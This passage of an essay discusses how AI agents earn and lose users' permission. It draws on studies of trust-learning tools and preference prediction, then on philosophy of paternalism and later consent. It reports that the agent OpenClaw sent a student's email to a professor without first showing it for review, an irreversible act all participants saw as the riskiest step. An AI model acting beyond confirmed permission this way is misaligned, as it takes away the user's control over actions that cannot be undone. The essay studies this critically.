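Hedwig has some protection against this. Developers can inspect what it has learned and withdraw trust in one area without resetting everything else. They can also set fixed limits that no number of approvals will loosen. But it does not yet account for whether a change can be undone, which matters most for Ana. Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on invented developers and 11 file changes, so nobody knows how real users would respond.

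Wu and colleagues built a system that predicts users' data-sharing choices. Its predictions matched people's answers 66.9% of the time with no record of their earlier decisions and 77.7% of the time with decisions from just one to four tasks. Those first few answers strongly affect its predictions, but new users give them before they have seen much of the agent. Even with the full record, the system would have shared data in about 15% of the cases where the person had chosen "never share". When it predicted only the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three quarters of the decisions to the user.

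Zhang and Zhang's ceiling would limit the damage from a wrong prediction. An agent with a good record could gain more freedom below the ceiling, but only the user could raise it. However many routine emails Ana approved, the agent would not have permission to pay an invoice as a result.

### Regretting an action that went well

A user may want to revisit a permission even though nothing went wrong. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing it to the student first. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning regret that the agent acted without authorisation even though it did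 the job well.

One student told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The student might have wanted to add something after seeing the draft. Permission given in advance can therefore feel inadequate when the agent acts on it, even to the person who gave it.

The students wanted to be asked first about some actions more than others. On a five-point scale, this wish averaged 4.65 for the email but 2.40 for a check of which assignment file to submit, although the researchers considered the assignment more important. The agent only recommended a file, so the student could still decide, but the email had already reached someone else and nobody could recall it. The experiment didn't separate these differences, so either could explain the result.

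The study is small, every student did the tasks in the same order, and the email went to a test account. The students were also new to OpenClaw and might have felt differently after 200 emails. Ana has had prompts for her supplier emails for two months and now wants them to stop. If a company kept every such prompt because newcomers want it, it would be ignoring what experienced users have learned about their own work.

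### Whether later approval justifies earlier interference

Suppose Ana wants her agent to delete files without asking her first, but the company refuses to allow it. Two months later, a confirmation prompt stops the agent from deleting the customer list, and she is glad the company refused. Her gratitude may seem to show that the company was right to overrule her.

Gerald Dworkin defended a version of this idea in *Paternalism*. He described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom, and called the child's eventual agreement *future-oriented consent*. Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, also justified paternalism by the consent of the person affected, and allowed that it may come afterwards. The reasoning is that overruling someone is wrong because it goes against her will, so her later endorsement removes the main objection.

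The usual reply is that the interference may itself cause the person to endorse it. A brainwashed person may thank the people who brainwashed her, but her thanks don't justify what they did. Software can have a similar but milder effect. If the company never lets Ana switch off the prompts, she may come to believe she prefers being asked, though she might have grown just as fond of auto-approve.

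A company could test for this by randomly giving half its users the setting they asked for and keeping prompts for the rest. If 80% of each group were content a year later, that would not show which policy was better. The company would also have to question the people who had left, since those who most resented the prompts may have switched to another agent. Asking only the users whom a prompt had saved from harm would be even worse, because they have the most reason to favor prompts.

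The endorsement also comes too late to guide the decision. When the company refuses Ana's request, it can only predict that she will approve, and a company that benefits from a setting will find it easy to predict that users will come to like it. Later approval is better evidence if she gives it for reasons she would have accepted beforehand, such as learning that her backup had never worked. Even then, a correct guess about what she wanted doesn't show that the company had her permission.

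Permission given in advance avoids most of these difficulties. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. Ana could give a much less drastic form of advance permission when she switches on auto-approve. The settings page could let her choose when to be asked to review her decision, whether on a set date, at the next change of model, or after the first serious failure. The later question would then come at her own request.
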